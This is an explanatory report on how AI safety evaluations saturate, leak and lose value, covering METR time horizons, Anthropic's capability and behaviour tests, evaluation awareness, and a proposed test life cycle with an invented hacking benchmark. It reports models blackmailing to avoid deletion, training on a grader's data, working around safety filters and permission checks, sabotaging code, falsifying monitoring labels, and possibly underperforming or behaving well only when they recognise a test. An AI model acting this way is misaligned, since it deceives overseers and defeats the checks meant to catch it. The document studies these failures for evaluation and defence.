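GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old tasks and 59 times as long on the new ones. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, which were very wide. But estimates for recent models generally rose and those for the oldest models fell, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

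METR had also changed the software that runs the tests. To separate the effect of the new software from that of the new tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. Two models scored significantly higher with the old software, but METR concluded that the software change explained only a small share of the differences. Without this comparison and the 14 retested models, nobody could have told how much of the faster growth came from the new tasks.

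Other choices in the analysis also affect the estimates. In March, METR (2026) calculated that reasonable alternatives to its curve would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all human times are too short by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the growth rate stays the same. An error that increases with task length would change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not rule one out, because METR may have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks.

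Long tasks are the hardest to measure. METR's January set had 31 tasks that were at least eight hours long, but METR had human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. Timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported results on newer, harder tasks. It found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, a figure the old tasks could not have supported.

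The November results also show why converting one scale into another is risky, since a conversion that worked for one generation of models and tests may not work for the next. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. Claude Fable 5.2's record score is 24 points above GPT-5's, which by that rule would mean a horizon about 28 times GPT-5's 214 minutes, or roughly 100 hours. METR's highest figure was 27 hours. The two figures may come from different models, and METR had changed its tasks, so both could be correct.

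METR also added more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. A person might need as long for such a task as for a programming problem, so human working time alone can't show which of the two a model can do.

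## What happens when safety tests saturate or become known

AI developers use test results to help decide whether a model is safe to release and which protections it needs, so an outdated safety test can do more harm than an outdated leaderboard.

Some safety tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can break into a computer network, and others measure behaviour, such as whether it blackmails someone to avoid being shut down. Capability tests become less useful as models get better at the task. Behaviour tests can become less useful even when ability does not change, because developers train models on similar cases or because the models recognise the test.

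### Why a low score is stronger evidence than a high one

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, so testers use easier, related tasks that any model capable of the dangerous task should pass. A model that fails them probably lacks the dangerous capability, so a low score is *rule-out evidence*. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model can pass the easier tasks and still be unable to do the dangerous one.

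A *likelihood ratio* measures how much a result should change someone's mind. It compares how often dangerous and harmless models get that result:

odds of danger after the test = odds before × P(result | dangerous) / P(result | harmless)

If 95% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones pass a test, a pass multiplies the odds of danger by 9.5. If 95% of both pass, a pass leaves the odds unchanged. The table assumes that 95% of dangerous models pass and that the model had a 5% chance of being dangerous before the test.

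| Harmless models that pass | Effect of a pass on the odds | Chance of danger after a pass | Effect of a fail on the odds | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | × 9.5 | 33% | ÷ 18 | 0.3% |
| 60% | × 1.6 | 8% | ÷ 8 | 0.7% |
| 95% | × 1 | 5% | ÷ 1 | 5% |

In the middle row, a pass is weak evidence of danger, but a fail still divides the odds of danger by eight. A capability test can therefore still help rule out danger after a pass has stopped being a useful warning. But once nearly all new models pass, developers rarely get the informative result, a fail.

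Failing a test is convincing evidence that a model isn't dangerous only if dangerous models rarely fail it. A capable model can score low because it was given poor instructions or weak tools, or because it refused the task. If 30% of dangerous models failed instead of 5%, a fail in the top row would divide the odds that the model is dangerous by 3 instead of 18.

When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up a piece of low-level computer code, the model made it 190 times faster with the company's standard tools and 427 times faster with an experimental set. Only the second result exceeded a 300-fold speed-up, which Anthropic estimates would take a human expert about 40 hours.

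Faulty test items can also create false reassurance. As a check on more basic engineering ability, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified and set a threshold of 50%. The model solved 21.24 on average, just short of the 22.5 it needed. If a few of the 45 were among the faulty tasks that OpenAI reported later that month, Opus 4.6 may have fallen short because of those faults. The result made little difference, because Anthropic already had the protections that crossing the threshold would have required.

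### Saturated tests of research and hacking skills

One danger Anthropic tests for is a model that can do AI research without people, since progress might then outpace safety work. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its threshold was a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely. It had two sets of automated research tasks for showing that models fell short of that threshold.

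The table gives results from the system card, the document on testing and risks, that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code (standard tools) | 252× | 190× | 399× | 300×, or about 40 hours of expert work |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 17× | 34× | 52× | 4×, or 4–8 hours |
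| Write a compiler for a new programming language | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90%, or about 40 hours |
| Second set of research tasks | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

In February Anthropic described the first set as "no longer useful as rule-out evidence" and planned to drop it. Mythos Preview then crossed every threshold in the table except the compiler threshold. This shows the model still fails at some long tasks, but one task is weak evidence of how it would do on the rest of research. Anthropic had stopped running these tests by September, when it released Claude Mythos 5.1.

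High scores had also become harder to trust. In a forecasting task, Mythos Preview found the data the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on it. Anthropic excluded such runs from the final scores.

Anthropic's hacking tests saturated at about the same time. Cybench consists of security-competition puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Opus 4.6 solved nearly every puzzle at least once in 30 attempts. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at each of 35 Cybench puzzles, and the model succeeded every time.

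Anthropic's claim in February that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of its hacking tests was too broad. The model had scored only 66% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real software. Mythos Preview later scored 83%, so the test could still measure progress.

Saturated tests can hide a large difference between companies' models. Epoch AI later gave two reasons why some people had thought Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some had seen results for an earlier version, which was close to GPT-5.5. Many of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so they could not show how much better the April version was at turning software flaws into working attacks. Tests of the April version by the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and others, along with newer benchmarks, then revealed the gap.

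Harder tests remained informative. Opus 4.6 exploited flaws in Firefox only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so reliably in a test built from those flaws. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could also take over a simulated company network, a task they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulated industrial system. Anthropic limited access to a small group of partners after finding that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Static benchmarks such as Cybench could not have supported that decision, because Mythos Preview's predecessor already scored near the maximum.

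### A staff survey in place of the research tests

Most of Anthropic's automated research tests were saturated, so it based its judgement of Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model, given better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher in their area within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do so.

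Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In its final count, none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

Anthropic used the same argument in its February 2026 risk report, which covers the dangers from all its models. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

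METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies a more serious problem with the choice of answers. The lowest was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 1% would have given the same answers as sixteen who each put it at 45%. The likelihood ratio between those two situations is therefore 1, even though a 45% chance is far too high to rule the danger out.

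METR also thought the survey's wording might have influenced the answers. The survey's introduction described it as one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Following up only with people who gave worrying answers could push the result in the same direction, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. METR's earlier trials had also made it doubt that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

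Another objection, to the argument rather than the survey, is that AI might speed up research dramatically without replacing every researcher, for instance by running all the experiments while people choose the direction. Ruling out full replacement would not rule out the danger from such a speedup.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the original risk report alone. Evidence from public use isn't available when a company first decides whether to release a model.

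METR's independence was also limited because their agreement let Anthropic veto publication, although Anthropic did not remove anything from the review. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information.

### Judgement from daily use

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three months of improvements to its tools. This time the company did not follow up on the answers, though it suspected that following up would have lowered these numbers.

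Before any follow-up, five of 16 people gave worrying answers about Opus 4.6, and at most five of 18 did about Mythos Preview. Yet Anthropic considered Mythos Preview significantly more capable, and the other tests support this. The samples are too small for a precise comparison, but a survey that gives almost the same result for two such different models is a poor measure of how close they are to the threshold.

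By then, the survey was no longer the main evidence. Under a new version of its policy, Anthropic instead asked whether a model could replace the company's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. It decided that Mythos Preview could do neither, mainly because staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them.

Anthropic acknowledged that outsiders would find this judgement hard to check, and published examples of the model's mistakes to help explain it. In one, Mythos Preview had finished making a program faster, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a better measurement by chance. Such examples show weaknesses in research judgement, but the company selected them, so they can't show how common the weaknesses are.

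It also began to measure whether its models were improving faster than before, using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A steady trend would make it unlikely that AI was accelerating overall progress, but a faster trend could have many causes.

With Mythos Preview, the trend became 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on where Anthropic divided the data, so Anthropic could not use the measure to rule out the danger. It instead interviewed the people involved and concluded that human research had produced the gains, but admitted that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public. By September, later models had returned to roughly the earlier rate of improvement, which makes a one-time jump more plausible.

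### Uplift trials, expert ratings and internal problems

For biological risks, Anthropic also runs *uplift trials*, which compare what people achieve with and without a model's help. These trials measure the real danger more directly than question sets do, but they are slow and usually small.

In one trial for Opus 4.6, 20 biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours to plan a novel piece of biological work. Those using Claude scored about twice as high as those who had only the internet, although expert graders did not broadly consider any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Results with Opus 4.6 and its predecessor did not differ significantly, but with such small groups, this is only weak evidence that the two models helped equally.

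In another trial, experts wrote the steps of a difficult virology procedure, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic originally treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, so a model now has to help people much more before the result counts as a warning.

| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
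|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |

None of these results crossed either threshold, so the change did not affect the decision on Opus 4.6. But the people using Opus 4.5 had come within about one failure of the old threshold. The groups had different amounts of time, so it is unclear whether Opus 4.6 was really less helpful.

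Expert ratings can vary widely. For Mythos 5.1, specialists rated the model's help with dangerous scenarios on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for insights that only a few leading experts could provide. Two chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The biology experts' median rating was 2. No expert has yet given a model a 4, which helps rule out that level of capability if the experts know how to get the most from a model. Anthropic says that doing so is difficult and error-prone even for experienced researchers.

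Anthropic has also built a new research test, CoBench, from technical problems its engineers have solved. The model receives the company's code, logs and messages from before the fix and has to find the cause of the problem. Anthropic believes a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, so a lower score is again evidence that the model can't replace them.

Mythos 5.1 fell short of that level. Staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work than Claude Opus 5, but it scored slightly worse, possibly because it tended to stop investigating sooner. If so, a low score on CoBench may partly reflect how a model spends its effort.

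Outside testing can reduce reliance on a company's view of its own product. METR had ten working days to test Mythos 5.1 and found that it generally beat public models but remained below expert level on the two tasks that required the most judgement. But METR still relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including results on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined the risks from AI agents these companies use internally.

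Some critics think companies respond too weakly to the doubts they admit. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic concedes several objections in its August report but leaves its conclusions unchanged. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

### An influence-campaign test without a verdict

Anthropic also tests whether a model could run a deceptive political campaign on social media. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* traces the test to the April system card for Mythos Preview. The model operates in a simulated network, where it can create accounts, publish posts and track their effects, and must deal with obstacles such as account bans. It tries to discourage people from voting for a candidate in one scenario and to inflame divisions within a country in the other. Anthropic uses a version of the model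 with less safety training because the ordinary version refuses.

Anthropic updated the method for Claude Opus 5. With the updated method, Mythos 5.1 had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on the two scenarios, up from 24.0 and 23.5 for Mythos 5. These scores were in the range that Anthropic associates with its more serious danger level, at which a model can run such campaigns with less than 10% human oversight, win people's trust and change their beliefs without their noticing.

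Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated and because the targets of the campaign were other copies of Claude, whose reactions may not match those of real people. Both objections are reasonable, but the test still showed a rise in capability, since Mythos 5.1 was clearly ahead of earlier models. It could not show whether that rise had made the model dangerous to real people.

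When a test can no longer rule out a danger, a company must decide what to do. Anthropic isn't certain that its models have crossed the threshold for known biological weapons, but it treats them as if they had and applies the corresponding protections. For influence campaigns, it left the classification open while it strengthened its protections and developed a more realistic test.

A low score on a poor test is not reassuring either. Anthropic plans to drop a test in which models design DNA fragments that could get past DNA suppliers' safety checks. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten targets, well below the level of concern. But the automatic grader could reject designs that might work and accept ones that would not, so the result was weak evidence that the model lacked this ability.

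### How training uses up a behaviour test

When a company can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, it can argue that the model is unlikely to misuse that ability. After the results of the research tests became unclear, Anthropic published a report making this kind of argument about the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR (2026) also reviewed that report. Such arguments depend heavily on tests of how the model behaves.

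A model passes a behaviour test by showing no bad behaviour. Suppose 98% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones pass. Passing then divides the odds that a model is unsafe by about five. If developers train the unsafe models on similar cases until 98% of them also pass, passing no longer changes the odds.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested how well such training carries over to other situations, using three fictional scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. In the blackmail scenario, the model learns from a company's emails that an executive plans to delete it and that the executive is having an affair.

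The researchers generated thousands of scenarios with a similar structure and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour in them. They also tried a quite different set, in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma.

| Training examples | Amount of text, in tokens | Bad behaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
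| The same, with careful ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two models look equally safe on these tests, but the model trained to give advice behaved best on a broader automated audit that included situations unlike the tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like the tests did not reduce bad behaviour on the audit's separate measures. They warn that this kind of training can make problems harder to detect without making the model much safer.

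A released model showed the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from the training examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

Kutasov and colleagues still consider it sensible for developers to train on a tested behaviour when the problem is narrow, such as a particular trick for getting around a model's safety training. It is a problem when the tested behaviour stands for a much wider failing, as blackmail does. Their evidence comes mainly from one older model and an older version of the audit, so the size of the effect could differ for newer models.

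A test can become known simply because people publish it. The researchers used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 partly because their training text was collected before Anthropic publicly described the blackmail scenario. Later models may have been trained on text that describes it. Anthropic's post *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, whereas Opus 4 had blackmailed in up to 96% of cases. Better training probably explains much of the improvement, but familiarity with the scenario could also have helped.

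Researchers can use new scenarios to check how far an improvement extends. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes leading models from several developers sabotaging code, helping with fraud and falsifying labels meant for monitoring AI. These selected case studies do not measure how often such behaviour occurs, but they show that a model can do well on an old scenario and still fail seriously on a new one.

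AI may also make behaviour tests lose their usefulness faster. Anthropic has had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten measured failings, and the agents can try far more ideas than a small team of people. Anthropic cautions that such tests are "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

### Evaluation awareness

Even a new behaviour test can mislead if the model recognises it as a test. This *evaluation awareness* can come from small clues, such as an unusually convenient temptation, a simulated computer that lacks files a real one would have, or unnatural writing from another model playing the user.

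Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of real situations of some kind, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the tests, then

measured rate of bad behaviour = (1 − a) × r

A model that misbehaves 10% of the time in real use, but never when it recognises a test, would have a measured rate of 5% if it recognised half the tests and 0.1% if it recognised 99% of them. Its score can therefore improve even if its real behaviour does not. Real models are less consistent, and recognising a test does not always make them behave better, but when it does, the test understates how often they misbehave.

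The easiest way to measure test awareness is to count how often a model says it might be in a test. Anthropic does this in its automated audit, in which one AI model tests another in about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions, and a third scores the results. Mythos 5.1 raised the possibility of a test about as often as earlier models did.

This method misses any awareness that the model does not put into words. It may also become less reliable, because Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. A steady count could mean that models are no more aware than before, or that they are more aware but mention it less often.

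In a more direct method, researchers find patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognising a test, suppress them and run the test again. If the model now behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. Unchanged behaviour is reassuring only if the suppression worked and did not disrupt the model in other ways. Anthropic applied this method to Opus 4.6, with tests that included blackmail-type scenarios, deception and flattery. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes similar work on Mythos Preview.

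Developers can also make tests more realistic. Anthropic bases some audit sessions on real work by its staff, but only sparingly, because the audit could otherwise become too focused on one situation and because a model may detect something odd in records of another model's work. The company lists further gaps in the audit, including very long tasks, conversations in languages other than English, work in teams of AI agents, and tasks that are impossible unless the model breaks out of its test environment.

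Monitoring real use avoids many of the clues in artificial tests. Anthropic's internal monitoring found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters or permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, excluding any cases the monitoring missed. In August the company also raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during hacking tests.

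Evaluation awareness can also undermine capability tests. A model that recognised a test of dangerous skills might deliberately do badly, making its low score false evidence that it lacks those skills. Anthropic monitors for this and found no instances in Mythos 5.1.

A model could also affect the test more directly. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to repair the software for the model's own evaluations and analyse the results. The company considered the risk small for that model but warned that staff might in future accept changes to a test without fully understanding them.

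### Catching regressions with a saturated behaviour test

A behaviour test can still be useful after every recent model has scored perfectly on it. Developers change their training with each model, and a change meant to improve one skill can damage behaviour elsewhere. If a new model fails a test that earlier models passed, the developer has a specific problem to investigate.

Failing a safety test can be strong evidence that a model was badly trained, even when passing is only weak evidence that it was trained well. Suppose a well-behaved model fails in 0.1% of attempts and a badly trained one in 5%. A single failure multiplies the odds of bad training by 50, while a single pass reduces them by only about 5%. A failure is even more worrying if the developer has trained the model on similar cases, because those are the cases it should handle best.

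A test's size determines which regressions it can catch. If a model misbehaves in 1% of cases, a test with 300 independent prompts has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. If the model misbehaves in 0.1% of cases, the chance is 26%.

Anthropic's test of harmful requests about elections has 300 prompts. Without the instructions it normally receives in the Claude app, Mythos 5.1 handled 99.67% of them safely, while the four comparison models all scored 100%. The difference is about one failure in 300, which is within the margin of error, so it does not show that safety declined. Staff can still read the failed conversation and write similar prompts to find out whether the problem is real.

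By the same reasoning, a saturated capability test has a smaller use as a check on a model's other results. If a more advanced model's score on it suddenly drops, the model is unlikely to have lost a dangerous skill. The drop is more plausibly due to a fault in the testing software, a refusal or deliberate underperformance, any of which would also cast doubt on the model's low scores on harder tests.

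## How to manage the life cycle of safety evaluations

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), safety tests influence both release decisions and a company's next round of safety training and research. Someone therefore has to manage a safety test from before its first use until long after its last. The work has five stages: registration, operation, overlap with a successor, retirement and archiving. Different organisations already carry out parts of this cycle.

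Breakwater, a hacking test invented here as an example, has 120 tasks. In each one, an AI agent must reach a protected file in a simulated company network. All of the test's scores and dates are also made up.

### Registration

Before a safety test is used on any model, the test's owner writes down which decision it informs, which score would change that decision, and what would justify retiring the test. Without this record, a developer could choose the threshold after seeing the score.

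Breakwater helps a developer decide whether to release a model without extra protections against hacking. Security experts estimate that a model able to attack real companies would solve at least 60% of the tasks. With 120 tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the benchmark's owner sets the threshold at 50%. A score at or below the threshold is rule-out evidence, and a higher score means the developer must add the protections.

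The owner also registers what will trigger a repair, a replacement or retirement:

| What the owner monitors | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| best score of any model | 30% | start building a successor |
| share of faulty tasks | 5% | repair the test and rescore old results |
| share of faulty tasks | 20% | retire the test |
| share of tasks with leaked solutions | 10% | replace those tasks |
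| new models in a row that score above 50% | four, from at least two developers | retire the test after an overlap period |

San Joaquin and colleagues avoided fixed thresholds because their seven criteria are meant for every kind of benchmark. The owner of a single test can set more specific ones. The first trigger is set early because a good replacement may take a year to build.

The record should also cover how testers run each model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends grading all models the same way but allows evaluators to adapt prompts and settings to find out what a model can do at its best. They should document each change and its effect on the results. This flexibility matters for a test like Breakwater because instructions that suited last year's model could make a more capable one look harmless.

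Owners sometimes have good reasons to change a threshold, so they should record when and why they changed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) opens with a list of changes since the previous report, including new thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Readers can then check which threshold applied to which model.

### Operation

While a test is in use, its owner has to watch the scores, check the tasks and record who has seen them.

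A leaderboard's measure of saturation is a poor guide to whether a danger test still works. Suppose the five best models score between 3% and 5% on Breakwater. The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues would be about 0.94, or "very high", because the scores are so close together, yet the test could still rule out danger for all five models. If the best model scored 97% and the fifth-best 62%, the index would fall below 0.01, or "very low", although the test could no longer rule out danger for any of the five. The test's owner should therefore track how far new models' scores are from the 50% line.

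Regular audits catch faulty tasks. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) lists problems that audits have found in widely used tests of AI agents, including incomplete checks, test software that agents can exploit, contamination and missing statistical tests. Among other safeguards, it recommends grading control submissions. For example, a benchmark's owner could submit a solution known to work and a worthless one, and confirm that only the first passes.

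Breakwater's owner audits 30 randomly chosen tasks every six months. If nine of the 120 tasks are faulty, the sample has a 93% chance of including at least one of them. In month 12, the owner finds a task with a network whose server never starts. The owner then checks all 120 tasks and finds eight more with the same fault, so no model could have solved those nine.

The faults had already affected a release. Model B had solved 57 of the 120 tasks, or 47.5%, so its developer had released it without extra protections. On the 111 working tasks, its score is 51.4%, which is above the threshold for those protections. The owner informs the developer, who now has to add them.

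The log of who has seen the tasks should include AI models as well as people. When evaluators test a model through its developer's online service, the tasks pass through the developer's computers and may be stored there. If a later model does suspiciously well, the evaluation's owner can look up which companies had access to which tasks.

A hacking test can also cause an incident if an agent gets out of the simulated network. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, saving evidence and checking containment before testing resumes. The saved evidence can also show whether an agent got its score by looking up the answers.

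### Overlap with a successor

Model B's score was also high enough to start work on a successor to Breakwater. By month 24, its owner has 80 harder tasks in which simulated security staff try to stop the intruder. Four models take both tests.

| Model | Breakwater (111 working tasks) | Successor (80 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 23% | 6% |
| B | 51% | 19% |
| C | 68% | 33% |
| D | 81% | 49% |

If we apply the linking formula explained earlier with a slope of 1, the successor is about 1.5 units harder than Breakwater. A score of 50% on Breakwater therefore corresponds to about 18% on the successor.

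But the experts propose a line of 40% for the new test. They argue that the new test resembles a real attack more closely, so a model that solves fewer than 40% of its tasks probably couldn't harm a real company. By the same formula, 40% on the new test corresponds to 75% on Breakwater. Model C is above the old line but below the proposed one, so its developer could remove the protections.

The experts may be right, because a more realistic test can justify a different line. Linking can't settle whether they are, but it shows how much more lenient the new line is, which nobody could tell from the successor's scores alone. The stricter result counts during the overlap period, so Model C keeps its protections until outside reviewers accept the new line. If evading security staff turned out to be a separate skill from breaking in, linking would not work, and the reviewers would have to judge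 the new line without it.

### Retirement with a public report

In month 30, Model E becomes the fourth new model in a row to score above 50%, and the owner retires Breakwater. The public report gives the reason, the faults found, every model's score and the difference between the old and new lines. It also explains that past scores at or below 50% remain evidence about the models that received them, with the tools available at the time, and that higher scores do not prove a model was dangerous.

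San Joaquin and colleagues recommend showing a benchmark's version wherever its name appears, with a permanent identifier like the ones journals use for papers. Model B's scores would then appear as 47.5% on Breakwater 1.0 and 51.4% on Breakwater 1.1, so readers would not mistake the difference for progress.

### Archiving

The archive needs to include the tasks, the software that simulates the networks, the grading program, the log of who saw the tasks, and complete records of every attempt. Because the tasks could help real attackers, only approved researchers have access.

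The owner keeps running 20 of the tasks on each new model as a regression check. If a strong model should solve each one 95% of the time, it has about a 0.3% chance of solving 15 or fewer, so a score that low would call for an investigation.

Researchers can also use the archive to review old claims, provided it includes records of the attempts. Suppose someone discovers three years later that Model A had refused 14 of the tasks and that Breakwater had counted these refusals as failures. Model A solved 26 of the 111 working tasks. Even if it had solved all 14, its score would have been 36%, so the original decision stands.

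Artificial Analysis keeps a simpler public record. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists 14 tests under "Legacy Evaluations", including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, alongside the current tests. This is enough to explain an old ranking, but reviewing an old safety decision usually also requires the model's individual answers.

### AILuminate's hidden prompts

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, already has several parts of this life cycle. It measures how often chatbots give unsafe answers in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. It now includes safety tests in English, French and Chinese, and tests of "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

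The safety test has over 24,000 prompts per language, half in a public practice set and half in a hidden official set. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons then divided them between the two sets. A second AI system made up of several specialised models judges the answers.

Splitting one pool of prompts also helps detect contamination. If a developer has trained a model on the practice prompts, the model should do better on them than on the hidden ones. If each half has 12,000 prompts and the model answers about 5% of them unsafely, even a gap of 0.6 percentage points between the halves would be hard to explain by chance.

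MLCommons controls which results developers may advertise. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, developers can take an online practice test that uses about half of the full prompt set and the same private evaluator as the official test. They may use the results internally but may not publish them under the MLCommons name. This prevents developers from presenting practice scores as official ones. But a developer could adjust a model until its answers pass that evaluator. Comparing scores on public and hidden prompts would not reveal this, because the same evaluator grades both.

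MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that version 1.1 of AILuminate covers only single exchanges and leaves out hazards that develop over a longer conversation. A good result is therefore little evidence that an agent is safe when it works alone for hours.

### Generating new behaviour tests

Petri, a tool that Anthropic released for free in 2025, tests models with newly generated conversations instead of a fixed set of prompts. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, such as an AI agent discovering fraud at its company. One AI model plays the user and simulates the agent's tools, the model being tested responds, and another model scores the conversation. The wording and events differ each time, so developers can't train on the exact test, but they can still train on similar situations, which is how some earlier behaviour tests lost their value.

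Models can recognise new scenarios as tests, too. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the results of Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic said little about whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to discount a good result.

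The owner of a generated test should register the scenario descriptions, the model that runs the conversations and the model that scores them. A newer conversation model may produce harder situations, and a newer scoring model may be stricter, so replacing either one calls for an overlap period even if the descriptions stay the same.

### EU and NIST guidance

The EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several places. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* points to their role in deciding which general-purpose models pose "systemic risks", meaning risks large enough to affect all of society. Developers of these models can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act.

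According to the International Network's summary, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a score reflects the model's performance and not, for example, a fault in the test. External validity means that the result also holds outside the test. Reproducibility means that others can obtain the same result.

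A worn-out test could easily fail these requirements, because contamination and broken tasks undermine internal validity, and evaluation awareness undermines external validity. The EU therefore has grounds to reject a safety claim that depends on such a test. But the three requirements cover the quality of an evaluation when a developer uses it, not how to replace it or archive its results.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary guidance in January 2026, with sections on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The comment period closed on March 31, but the International Network's guidance, completed in July, still cites the draft.

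The International Network builds on that draft and advises evaluators to check for saturation and contamination before choosing a test. Its guidance doesn't cover tests of behaviour, uplift trials or most of the problems specific to testing AI agents. It also leaves out how to build new tests and interpret results, so evaluators who need to replace something like Breakwater or a blackmail test will need other guidance.

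In November NIST published a draft on uplift trials, one of the missing subjects. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comments until February 22 ("SI" stands for super intelligence).

### A proposal for EU deprecation lists

San Joaquin and colleagues propose that the EU's AI Office keep official lists of deprecated benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological or chemical weapons. They think two provisions of the AI Act support this. One concerns benchmarks for high-risk AI systems, and the other lets the Commission add benchmarks for classifying general-purpose models. The second fits better because leading developers use dangerous-capability benchmarks on general-purpose models.

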